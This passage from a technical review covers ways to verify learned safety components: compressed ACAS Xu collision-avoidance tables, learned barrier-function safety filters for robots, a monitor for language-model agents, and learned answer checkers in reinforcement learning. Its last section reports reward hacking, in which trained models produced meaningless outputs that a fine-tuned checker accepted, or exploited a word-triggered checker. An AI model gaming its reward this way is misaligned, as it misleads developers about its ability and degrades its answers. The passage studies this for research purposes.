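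Even the separate figure for turns counts all disagreements equally. If the table gives a strong left turn, the network disagrees with it whether it gives a weak left turn, a right turn or no turn. The 57–70% figure therefore doesn't mean that the networks would fail to warn in 30–43% of dangerous encounters.

Another reason for caution is that the networks probably weren't trained on these tables. Julian and colleagues trained on a table with 120 million points. Boniol and colleagues' five tables have about 90 million points each, or 450 million together, and each distinguishes ten values of the time to lost vertical separation, while the networks have nine. Boniol and colleagues also cite the ACAS Xu standard of December 2020, which is later than the networks. They don't discuss the difference or state whether they tested each network only on the time values for which it was trained. Some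 of the disagreement may therefore come from changes to the table, or from running a network on time values it wasn't trained for. Julian and colleagues' earlier single network did much better against its own table, with 90–94% agreement on turns. It too did worse on turns than overall, so there is good evidence for a gap, but the 57–70% isn't a reliable measure of the loss from compression alone.

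### Storing the network's errors

Jia and Rinard proposed finding every disagreement between the network and the table by rounding each sensor reading to the nearest grid value before the network receives it. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For one network in a simplified system, checking all 860,672 inputs took under a second. A conventional proof program took 171 seconds to check a single property of the larger of their two networks. Running the aircraft's actual software on every input also removes doubt about rounding in the arithmetic. Their two networks agreed with the table at 96.9% and 98.5% of points.

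Once engineers have a complete list of the network's errors, they can build a Safety Net, which combines the network with a small table of the points where the network is wrong. The system checks the table first and runs the network only if the table has no entry. A poor network only makes the table bigger, as with the backup filter in a learned Bloom filter.

Christensen and colleagues published the first open-source Safety Nets in August 2026, for Julian and Kochenderfer's simplified systems. They trained and tested the networks on the entire grid. Testing on the training data is acceptable here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive, but it would be a mistake in most machine learning.

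| | Turns (HorizontalCAS) | Climbs and descents (VerticalCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems agree with their tables at every grid point. For climbs and descents, however, storing the 2% of points that the networks get wrong takes up over 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would cut the total to about 20 MiB.

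Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their Safety Nets with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, which makes the savings look larger than they are. The tables they compressed are much smaller. The one for climbs and descents takes 1.22 GB with all its scores, according to Julian and Kochenderfer. The Safety Nets also leave out the scores, because the networks were trained only to pick the best advisory. A plain list of the best advisories for climbs and descents, with one byte for each of the 36.5 million points, would take about 35 MiB. The list for turns would take about 2 MiB. Both lists are smaller than the published Safety Nets. Networks might save more space on a full ACAS Xu grid, which would have around 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, but Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes don't predict that case.

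The guarantee covers grid points, but real aircraft are usually between them. Christensen and colleagues round each reading to the nearest grid value, as Jia and Rinard do. In the system for turns, the two largest distances on the grid are 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so an intruder at 51,000 feet gets the advisory for 48,000. Rounding ensures that the network runs only on inputs that have been checked, but it doesn't show that the advisory for 48,000 feet is right at 51,000.

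*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) described the original Safety Net, which covered the space between the table's grid points. They divided this space into boxes with grid values at the edges and used proof programs to check whether the network's advisories anywhere in a box were consistent with the table. If a proof failed, they stored the box. This gives a stronger guarantee than checking only the grid points, but it is harder to obtain. They obtained it for 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and both aircraft at the same height.

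Neither kind of Safety Net addresses collisions directly. If the table would steer an aircraft into an intruder, a neural network that copies the table perfectly will do the same.

### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues tested the networks because they were proposing an alternative, the binary decision diagram, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions with identical parts merged. For example, a rule might answer "yes" if y is true and at least one of x and z is true. A full tree that asks about all three in turn needs seven questions. A diagram that asks about y first can answer "no" immediately if y is false. If y is true, it asks about x, and it asks about z only if x is false. This diagram needs only three questions and always gives the same answer as the full tree.

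For ACAS Xu, the researchers wrote each grid point as 30 binary digits and built a diagram that tests those digits. Neighbouring points usually have the same advisory, so they chose a numbering in which neighbouring values differ in only one digit, which allows more of the diagram to be merged. The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size. For one table, a better order cut the diagram from about 902,000 tests to 484,000.

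The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total, while each original table takes up 944 MB. The networks are smaller, at about 0.5 MB per table, but 12 MB is well within the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues aimed for. Boniol and colleagues turned the diagrams into program code, compared its output with the tables at every grid point, and found no differences. On a desktop computer, the largest diagram took 0.45 microseconds per decision on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

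Exact diagrams can also be used to check properties of the tables themselves. A program builds a second diagram of the states that would violate a property and computes whether the two overlap. Boniol and colleagues did this for the ten properties from Reluplex and found that the tables violate several of them. For example, two of the five tables don't always order a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues had tested that property on only one network, so the networks and tables don't necessarily disagree. But when a table conflicts with a sensible-sounding property, someone still has to decide which one to correct. A Safety Net doesn't help with that decision, because it is defined to take the table as correct.

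The diagrams are seriously limited because they store only the best advisory and no scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores when several intruders are near, because it combines the scores for each intruder before choosing a turn. When the sensors are uncertain, it also averages the scores over several possible positions. Suppose that left scores −1 and right −2 for one intruder, while left scores −50 and right −3 for another. The best advisories conflict, but the summed scores are −51 for left and −5 for right, so the aircraft should turn right. Boniol and colleagues' diagrams therefore work for only one intruder at a time, and storing the scores would make them much larger. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets also lack the scores, while the 45 networks provide only approximate ones.

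### What the European regulator asks for

Anyone who wants to fly such a system in Europe must convince the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its main guidance on machine learning, a concept paper whose Issue 02 was published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In June 2026 EASA released a Proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comment, which would extend the guidance to other kinds of AI and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

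Concept papers are guidance, not law. EASA made its first regulatory proposal on AI in 2025 and planned a second for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed the 2025 amendment and Issue 03 as proposed.

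Under Issue 02, a developer must give numerical limits on how much worse a model might do on new inputs than on its training data. The developer must also check the model against its requirements after training and again in the form that will run on the aircraft, and show that it behaves stably across all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones. EASA acknowledges that the usual statistical limits are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

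Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets these demands by design. Its output is checked against the specification at every grid point and every error is corrected, so the gap between training and use is exactly zero at those points. This is their reading of the guidance, not a ruling by EASA. Proposed Issue 03 would split the demand for numerical limits into two requirements: evidence after training and a limit set in advance. A Safety Net would satisfy the first, but Christensen and colleagues concede that the second would remain hard to meet for large networks. The software can detect encounters outside the grid with a simple range check, but another part of the aircraft's systems then has to deal with them.

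## Safety filters for robots: learned barrier functions

An ACAS Xu table gives an advisory for every situation on its grid, so engineers can compare a network with it entry by entry. Most robots have no such table. Their engineers start with a list of states to avoid, such as touching a person or leaving the road, and equations for how the machine moves. From these they can build a safety filter, which checks each command from the robot's controller before it reaches the motors and alters only the unsafe ones. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, such a filter is independent of the controller, so engineers can put one around a controller they don't trust, including a learned one.

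A command can be dangerous well before it causes harm. A car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to identify the states from which harm can still be avoided.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, assigns a number to each state x. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, which must not include any state the engineers want to avoid. For every state in the safe set, the machine must also have some command available that gives

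dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

where α is a positive constant. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give a more general definition, in which any function that increases with h and is zero at h = 0 can replace α × h. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero.

This condition keeps the system inside the safe set because it prevents the product h × e^(αt) from falling. The product changes at a rate of e^(αt) × (dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so h at time t is at least h(0) × e^(−αt). If α is 1 per second and h starts at 10, then h is at least 3.7 after one second and 0.07 after five, and it never reaches zero. The argument requires the condition to hold in every state the system passes through.

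Suppose a car is at distance d from a stationary obstacle, moving towards it at speed v, and can brake at a rate of up to a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so we can use

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If the car accelerates at a rate u (negative for braking), then d changes at a rate of −v and v at a rate of u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a)

Full braking (u = −a) makes this zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0. A safe command therefore always exists. Rearranging the condition gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

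u ≤ a × (αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s with a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. With α = 1, the filter allows acceleration of up to 5 m/s² when the obstacle is 80 m away. At 60 m, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 m, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully.

Suppose the sensor reads 42 m when the obstacle is really 38 m away. The filter calculates that h is 2 and requires braking at only 4.5 m/s². The true value is −2, and even with full braking the car would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a car 42 m away. If engineers know that the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 4 m, they can restore the guarantee by subtracting 4 from h. An error in the formula for h has the same effect as a sensor error. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to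 stop, so the original formula overstates h by 10.

A learned h can be too high in the same way, but engineers usually don't know by how much.

### Why engineers learn the function

Few machines have a formula as simple as the one for braking. Sum-of-squares programming, a standard way to compute h, generally requires the equations of motion and h to be polynomials. Another method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failures, much as Bak and Tran did with aircraft, and computes a safety value for every point on a grid. A grid with 50 levels for each of eight quantities has 39 trillion points.

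In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a network for a car model with eight such quantities. The network also takes in the shape of the track's edges, the road's friction and the strength of possible disturbances, so engineers don't have to repeat the calculation for each new road. They used it as a filter on a full-sized car driven near the limit of its grip. Lap times with the same racing controller varied by only 3.1% across three versions of the filter. This suggests the flexibility slows the car little, but lap times don't measure safety.

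Sometimes engineers have only recordings of how the machine moved, not its equations of motion. A robot with a camera receives pixels instead of distances. Some hazards, such as spilling a drink, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define with a formula.

Vertovec and colleagues train a network as a barrier function by sampling states and penalising the network when h is too low at a safe state, when h is too high at an unsafe one, and when the rate condition fails. Even if the total penalty reaches zero, the condition is certain to hold only at the samples. The machine also passes through the states between them, so the proof no longer applies by itself. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) note in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* that learned barrier functions have improved safety in practice but generally lack a formal guarantee.

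### Checking the network after training

One repair is to train the network as usual and then try to prove that the condition holds between the samples. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small regions (triangles, if there are two state variables). For each region, they compute upper and lower limits on the network's output, its slope and the machine's motion, and combine these into limits on the rate condition. If the lower limit satisfies the condition, it holds throughout the region. If the upper limit violates it, the network isn't a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the program splits the region in two and checks each half.

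The method proved all six test networks valid. It took 1.7 seconds on a network with two layers of 64 units, compared with 635 seconds for a general-purpose solver. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, while the solver ran out of time. The time didn't depend only on size, since another network with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and involved three million regions. The test systems were simple, and one was a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables.

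Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, developed an exact test for ReLU networks, the kind that Reluplex handles. The boundary of such a network's safe set consists of flat pieces. They prove that the system can never leave the set if and only if its motion on every piece points inwards or along the boundary. Their program finds one piece, follows neighbouring pieces until it has found them all, and checks each one.

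They tested 24 trained networks on systems with two to six variables and found 17 valid and seven invalid. An earlier method had determined validity for only five of the 24. The seven invalid networks show that training can produce an invalid barrier function even for a small system, but the 24 aren't a random sample, so seven in 24 isn't a general failure rate. The test also takes much longer as variables are added. A network with two layers of 96 units took 13 minutes to test on a two-variable system, while one with two layers of only 12 units took almost nine hours on a six-variable system.

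Ren and colleagues study barrier certificates, which apply the same idea to a system with a fixed controller. A certificate can prove that this system is safe, but it doesn't provide a filter for other controllers because it doesn't show that a safe command is available in each state. Vertovec and colleagues' method also covers the choice of command.

An invalid network may still be usable in part, so Vaisi and colleagues look for a smaller region in which the condition provably holds. They work with systems that move in discrete time steps. The network's safe set may consist of several disconnected parts, and such a system could jump in one step from a proven part to an unproven one. Their program therefore also checks the area around the proven part that the system could reach in one step. It requires a barrier network with a single hidden layer and a neural-network model of the machine.

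All three methods assume that the equations of motion are correct. A proof for a dry road doesn't cover a wet one.

### Training that produces a proof

Another repair is to change the training so that a successful result is valid by construction. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) feed whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples. At each layer, the program computes a shape that contains every possible output. The penalty depends on the worst value in the final shape, so if that value is acceptable, the value at every state in the set is too. A total penalty of zero therefore proves the certificate valid. If training fails, engineers get no certificate rather than a false one.

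The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, which had two to nine variables, from each of ten random starting points. On a system with eight variables, it took one second on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. These times are far shorter than the hours Ren and colleagues needed in six dimensions, partly because the networks were tiny and the training steered them towards functions that are easy to check.

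The perfect score also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. On a system with exponential terms in its equations, the smallest network never succeeded, and the best combination of settings in a separate comparison succeeded in nine of ten runs. On a simple linear system, the smallest network always succeeded, while the deepest succeeded in only 30–50% of runs. The method requires known equations of motion, and it produces certificates for fixed systems, not filters that choose commands.

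Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, don't need the equations. They use recordings of single steps, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. They join neighbouring states into triangles and make the barrier function flat on each one. They then require the barrier condition to hold at every corner with a safety margin of

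b × L × c

where b is the steepest slope of the barrier function, c is the size of the triangle, and L is a limit on how strongly the next state can depend on the current state and command. Between the corners, the outcome can differ from what the corners suggest by at most this margin, so the condition holds across the whole triangle.

The guarantee is certain rather than statistical, but it depends on knowing L. Engineers can estimate L from data, as Strong and colleagues point out, but if the estimate is too low, the margin is too small and the guarantee fails. The margin also rules out some safe sets, because it requires the system to move strictly inwards at the boundary.

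All the test systems had two state variables. One needed 10,201 recorded states, a grid of 101 by 101. With six variables, the same spacing would require about a trillion. Strong and colleagues can reduce this number by adding states only where the condition is hard to satisfy. For a simpler system, they started with a coarse grid and used 453 recorded states in total, though a uniform grid of 441 had also worked.

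### Calibrating the filter while it runs

Proofs of this kind can't be written for a robot that steers by camera, because nobody has equations for how the next image depends on the command. Researchers have instead used conformal calibration, which *ConformalGuard* used to set a threshold from a ranking of past scores. The standard version assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter. A robot's successive states violate this assumption because each one depends on the last.

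*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a version of conformal inference that works for sequences. Its method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, uses a network to estimate how safe the robot will remain if it carries out a given command and then avoids failure as well as it can. An ordinary switching filter hands control to a learned fallback policy when this estimate drops below a fixed threshold. Adaptive Conformal Filtering adjusts the threshold at every step.

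After each command, the filter computes a new safety estimate from the next camera image and records how much too high the earlier estimate was. It uses these records to choose a margin, which it subtracts from the next estimate to get a lower bound. If the target error rate is 20%, the margin might start at the 80th percentile of past overestimates. The filter counts an error when an overestimate exceeds the margin. With the researchers' settings, each error raises the percentile by four points and each step without an error lowers it by one, so the changes balance when one step in five is an error.

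The long-run error rate therefore approaches 20% whatever the robot encounters. If the adjustable rate also starts at 20%, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 21.7% on the error rate over 1,000 steps. The bound holds for any sequence because the margin becomes infinite after enough errors. The filter then has to use the fallback, and no overestimate can count as an error.

This guarantee limits the share of steps at which the network's new safety estimate falls below the lower bound predicted one step earlier. It is much weaker than a guarantee that the robot is never unsafe, because both numbers come from the same network. If the network fails to detect a glass door before and after a step, the estimates agree and the filter counts no error, even as the robot drives into the door. Errors can also cluster, because the limit applies to an average over time. With the researchers' settings,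 about 25 could occur in a row after a long period without any. Huriot and colleagues make clear that the fallback is not certified either, and is only the safest policy that training found.

They also write that, with a 20% target, at least 80% of the steps under the ordinary controller will meet the safety constraint in the long run. Their theorem doesn't imply this, because it only limits the average over all steps, including those under the fallback. If the fallback were in control 80% of the time and made no errors, every step under the ordinary controller could violate the constraint and the average would still meet the target.

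The researchers tested the method in simulation, averaging results over 16 runs with a simple car and 25 with a more realistic robot car.

| | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car: violations in about 600 steps | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Simple car with disturbed speed and steering: violations in about 600 steps | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Robot car: violations in 1,000 steps | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |
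| Robot car: goals reached | 5.92 | 1.16 | 0.80 |

The simple car's filter had a 20% target and the robot car's a 10% target. A violation here means that the network's safety estimate was too low, not that the car hit something, so the table, like the guarantee, depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Either filter also kept the robot car from reaching most of its goals.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) bounds actual failures instead. Engineers run the filtered system from N random starting states and count the k runs that enter a failure state. By the same ranking argument as in *ConformalGuard*, the chance that a new run fails is at most (k + 1)/(N + 1). The bound doesn't cover a robot moved to a different building, because its starting states then come from a different source. The bound also holds only on average over all possible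 sets of N runs, so an unlucky set can make it too optimistic.

Calibration can reduce unsafe behavior without eliminating it. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) added a calibrated margin to a filter for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The number of safe test episodes rose from 249 to 277 out of 360, leaving 23% unsafe.

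A margin can also be wider than necessary. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studied a simulated vehicle that must make inferences about a pedestrian. It treated rare failures of this inference separately from errors in the filter. This allowed it to certify a filter that intervened less often than one calibrated in the standard way.

### Filters that learn hazards from images

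Nobody can write a formula that takes an image's pixels and determines whether a robot is about to spill something, but people can label images as failures or not. A classifier trained on those labels can stand in for the list of states to avoid. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works badly with barrier functions. A classifier tends to give nearly the same score to all safe images and a very different one to all failures. A barrier function h built on it therefore barely changes as the robot approaches a failure, then drops suddenly. The safety filter works by limiting how fast h falls, so it needs h to fall gradually.

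Nakamura and colleagues found another problem in the training data. Earlier methods trained the safety estimates only on the actions of a cautious safety policy, so the estimates were inaccurate for the ordinary controller's commands, which the filter has to judge. Nakamura and colleagues trained on data from both the safety policy and the ordinary controller, and penalised sudden changes in the classifier's score. In simulations and on a real robot that used camera images to handle objects, their filter succeeded twice as often as earlier filters that switch abruptly to a fallback. These results are evidence that a smoother filter interferes less with the robot's work, but they don't prove that the barrier condition holds between the training examples.

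People may also disagree about how close to a failure is too close. *AnySafe* (2025) treats a state as unsafe if the network's internal representation of it is too similar to that of a chosen failure, and uses calibration examples to set the threshold. With different examples, the same network produced larger or smaller unsafe sets. In tests, the robot's minimum distance from the failure stayed above the chosen value.

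### A monitor and fallback for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, applies safety filters to agents that run on language models. Most filters for such agents block outputs that look harmful, but blocking isn't always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act causes the crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore train a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to a failure, and a fallback policy that supplies a safer action.

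In this approach, failure is defined by outcomes in the world, not by the wording of the agent's output. For a shopping agent, failure might mean letting the user's bank balance fall below a month's living costs. The monitor estimates how close to failure the agent will get, at the worst moment, if it takes the proposed action and then does its best to avoid failure. Suppose the user has $300 above the limit, and the agent is about to sign a contract that costs $200 now and $200 next month. A check on only the immediate result would approve the contract, because the balance would still be $100 above the limit. If no other money is coming in and nobody can cancel the contract, the balance will fall to $100 below the limit next month, so the monitor should reject the contract now.

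The filter is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, trained by trial and error in simulation. It can work with different agents without access to their weights. The researchers tested it on an agent that steers a car from written descriptions of the road, an agent that shops online within a budget, and an assistant that advises a driver. Monitors trained on outcomes predicted failures more accurately than monitors trained on substitutes such as labelled text. The complete filter also led to better safety and task performance than filters that only flag and block.

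In theory, an exact monitor and fallback would keep the agent safe when it starts in any state where safety is possible, but the trained model only approximates them. To keep replacement actions varied and coherent, the model also samples their words from a distribution that combines the safety scores with the original language model's probabilities. It can therefore produce an unsafe action even if the safety scores are correct.

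## Checking answers during training: matching rules replaced by models

A safety filter corrects a machine that is already running, while an answer checker is used earlier, when developers are still training a language model. The checker passes or fails each of the model's answers by comparing it with a reference answer, and training makes the passed answers more likely. The checker's errors therefore change the model, which changes the answers the checker later marks.

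An answer should pass if it means the same as the reference and fail otherwise, and the right verdict is usually clear. But nobody can list every way of writing a correct answer in advance, the way engineers can list the addresses on a blocklist or the points on an ACAS Xu grid. Programmers wrote rules for the common ways, and researchers later tried to cover the others with language models.

### How training from checked answers works

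The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its most common form, the model answers each question several times, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

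Suppose the model answers a question eight times and the checker passes two of the answers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passed answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Training therefore makes a right answer less likely if the checker failed it, and gives a wrong answer the same boost as a right one if the checker passed it. If the checker passes or fails all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

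The method became popular with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers scored mathematics, coding and logic by rules alone because they had observed that trained reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, a model raises its measured score without improving the quality the score stands for. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power.

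### How code compares two answers

Matching code usually works in stages. It first extracts the final answer from the response, for instance from a box the model was instructed to put it in. It then removes spaces and formatting commands and compares the text with the reference answer. If they differ, it may convert both to numbers and check whether they are nearly equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. For algebra, it may subtract one expression from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero, as x(x + 1) − (x² + x) does.

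*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that matching rules reject. A question asks for an acute angle, the reference answer is π/4, and a model answers 45°. These are the same angle in different units, so their numerical values, about 0.785 and 45, don't match. A programmer could add a rule for degrees, but the rules might then fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

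Many wrong rejections have more trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four configurations of matching code on the resulting pairs. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the kinds of answer each was designed to handle. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on half the pairs. With the library's default settings, 93% of the wrong rejections came from spaces and punctuation. For example, an expression might pass on its own but fail when followed by a full stop. These figures don't show how often the code misjudges real answers, because models don't produce all of Xin's rewrites equally often.

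### Precise rules that reject too much

Huang and colleagues measured the errors on real responses. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from language models of different strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each response as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

The paper reports each checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and its recall, the share of right answers that it accepts. On responses from the strongest model, three widely used rule-based checkers all had a precision of about 99% or more.

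Recall was lower. The three checkers averaged 86%, 92% and 93%. The paper's headline figure is the 86%, which comes from the weakest checker. That checker mostly compares text, and on average it marked 14% of the right answers wrong.

Recall also fell as the answering models grew stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, which only the stronger models can solve and the rules more often misjudge. Recall was 78–88% on the hardest of the four datasets and 35–58% on a separate set of general science questions. A fixed set of rules can therefore become less accurate during training because the model improves.

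All these figures depend on GPT-4o's labels. To check the labels, two people independently judged 1,000 responses, 200 from each of the five datasets. Their judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). The labels could still be wrong in one or two percent of cases, which matters when comparing a precision of 98% with one of 99.5%.

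### A model that reviews rejected answers

The rules were reliable when they accepted an answer but not when they rejected one, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker. It passes any answer the rules accept. If the rules reject an answer, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters compares it with the reference answer and decides whether it passes.

They used this hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks beforehand. Training with the rules alone raised the average to 55.0, and training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3 but took 25.7% longer. Each result comes from the best point in a training run, so some of the 2.3-point difference may be luck. But hybrids with a different reviewing model also beat the rules on a second mathematics dataset (60.6 against 58.7) and on science questions (45.0 against 41.4).

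The hybrid keeps one guarantee. It passes everything the rules pass, so it can't wrongly reject more answers than they do. However, it loses the rules' protection against wrong acceptance, because the reviewer can pass a wrong answer that the rules have correctly rejected. If the rules accept a share R of wrong answers, and the reviewer accepts a share M of the wrong answers that the rules reject, the hybrid's wrong-acceptance rate is

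R + (1 − R)M

The false-alarm rate of a learned Bloom filter has the same form, but here each error rewards a wrong answer. If R is close to zero, the total is close to M, however strict the rules are. Requiring both the rules and the reviewer to accept an answer would restore the protection but also reject more right answers than the rules alone.

The loss was already visible on the fixed data, where an average of 2.0% of accepted answers across the four datasets were wrong with the hybrid, up from 0.5% with the rules. The reviewer was also less repeatable than the rules, because Huang and colleagues ran it with some randomness in this test.

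### A more accurate reviewer that training exploited

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the reviewer by fine-tuning the same small model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

To test whether the checker's rewards were accurate during training, researchers had the model answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o's scores of the answers as a reference reward. The two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the fine-tuned checker's reward surged, and the reference reward later fell steeply. The model had started to produce meaningless outputs that the checker accepted as correct.

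The table compares four checkers. Its precision and recall figures are averages over the four fixed datasets, using responses from the strongest model. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition and one of the six benchmarks.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Benchmark average | AIME 2024 | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 92.9% | 55.0 | 15.3 | Close to the reference |
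| Hybrid, off-the-shelf reviewer | 98.0% | 95.7% | 57.3 | 20.4 | Close to the reference |
| Hybrid, fine-tuned reviewer | 98.1% | 96.8% | 55.6 | 17.8 | Parted from it after about 450 steps |
| Hybrid, yes-or-no reviewer | 99.4% | 98.1% | Not reported | 21.7 | Within 0.004 of it |

On the fixed data, the hybrid with the fine-tuned reviewer matched or beat the one with the off-the-shelf reviewer on both measures. In training, it did little better than the rules even at its best checkpoint, and accuracy later collapsed. On the second mathematics dataset, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best result was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rules. On science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the model scored 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before any training.

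The reviewer in the last row is xVerify, a model with three billion parameters that answers yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference at all seven reported checkpoints, the last at step 550. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because xVerify writes out no reasoning for strange text to disrupt, and because training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore irrelevant features. The experiment doesn't isolate either cause, because xVerify also differed from the fine-tuned reviewer in size, training data and accuracy.

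A separate test makes size an unlikely explanation. The researchers paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of fake answer that contained no solution. The fine-tuned reviewer accepted 18.8% of them on average, while a version of xVerify with only half a billion parameters accepted 0.1%. Some large models also did badly, including Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model that accepted 12.0%.

The off-the-shelf reviewer accepted 12.3% of the fake answers, yet the model trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find the flaw. If so, the fact that a model didn't exploit a checker during training doesn't show that the checker would withstand a stronger model. The same caution applies to the 550 training steps with xVerify.

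The reference reward may also have been too generous. The two human judges validated GPT-4o on ordinary responses, not on the meaningless ones that appeared late in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.6% of answers with no content. If GPT-4o accepted some of the meaningless outputs here, the true gap between the rewards was wider than the measured one.

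### Why accuracy on fixed data doesn't predict this

The responses in a fixed test come from models that nobody trained against the checker, so they include few outputs that would fool it. Suppose one output in 10,000 is meaningless and the checker accepts all such outputs. They add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate, and a test of 8,000 responses will probably contain at most one.

Training involves many more attempts. Huang and colleagues used 1,024 questions per step with eight answers each, so the model had produced about 3.7 million answers by step 450. When one of these is meaningless and the checker passes it, training makes similar outputs more likely. The effect is greatest on hard questions, because if the other seven answers fail, the meaningless one gets an advantage of +2.65. As such outputs become more common, the checker's error rate can rise from almost nothing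 to almost 100% without any change to the checker. Ordinary training, rather than an attacker, causes this distribution shift.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how different checking errors affect training by building faults into a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Rejecting correct answers mostly slowed learning. Even a checker that failed every answer written in English only delayed one model, which learned to answer in Chinese. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage if the model could learn to trigger the error. When the checker passed any answer within a certain distance of the right one, the models soon gave approximate answers and stopped improving.

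They then halved the range of accepted answers, keeping only the half above or the half below the right answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse final results, apparently because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. Choosing between the two checkers by their initial error rates would therefore have favored the worse one.

Random errors in checking do much less harm than systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues built a faulty checker that passed any answer containing a particular word, and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The word tended to appear in answers where the model wrote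 program code and then made up the code's output, so the training rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers.

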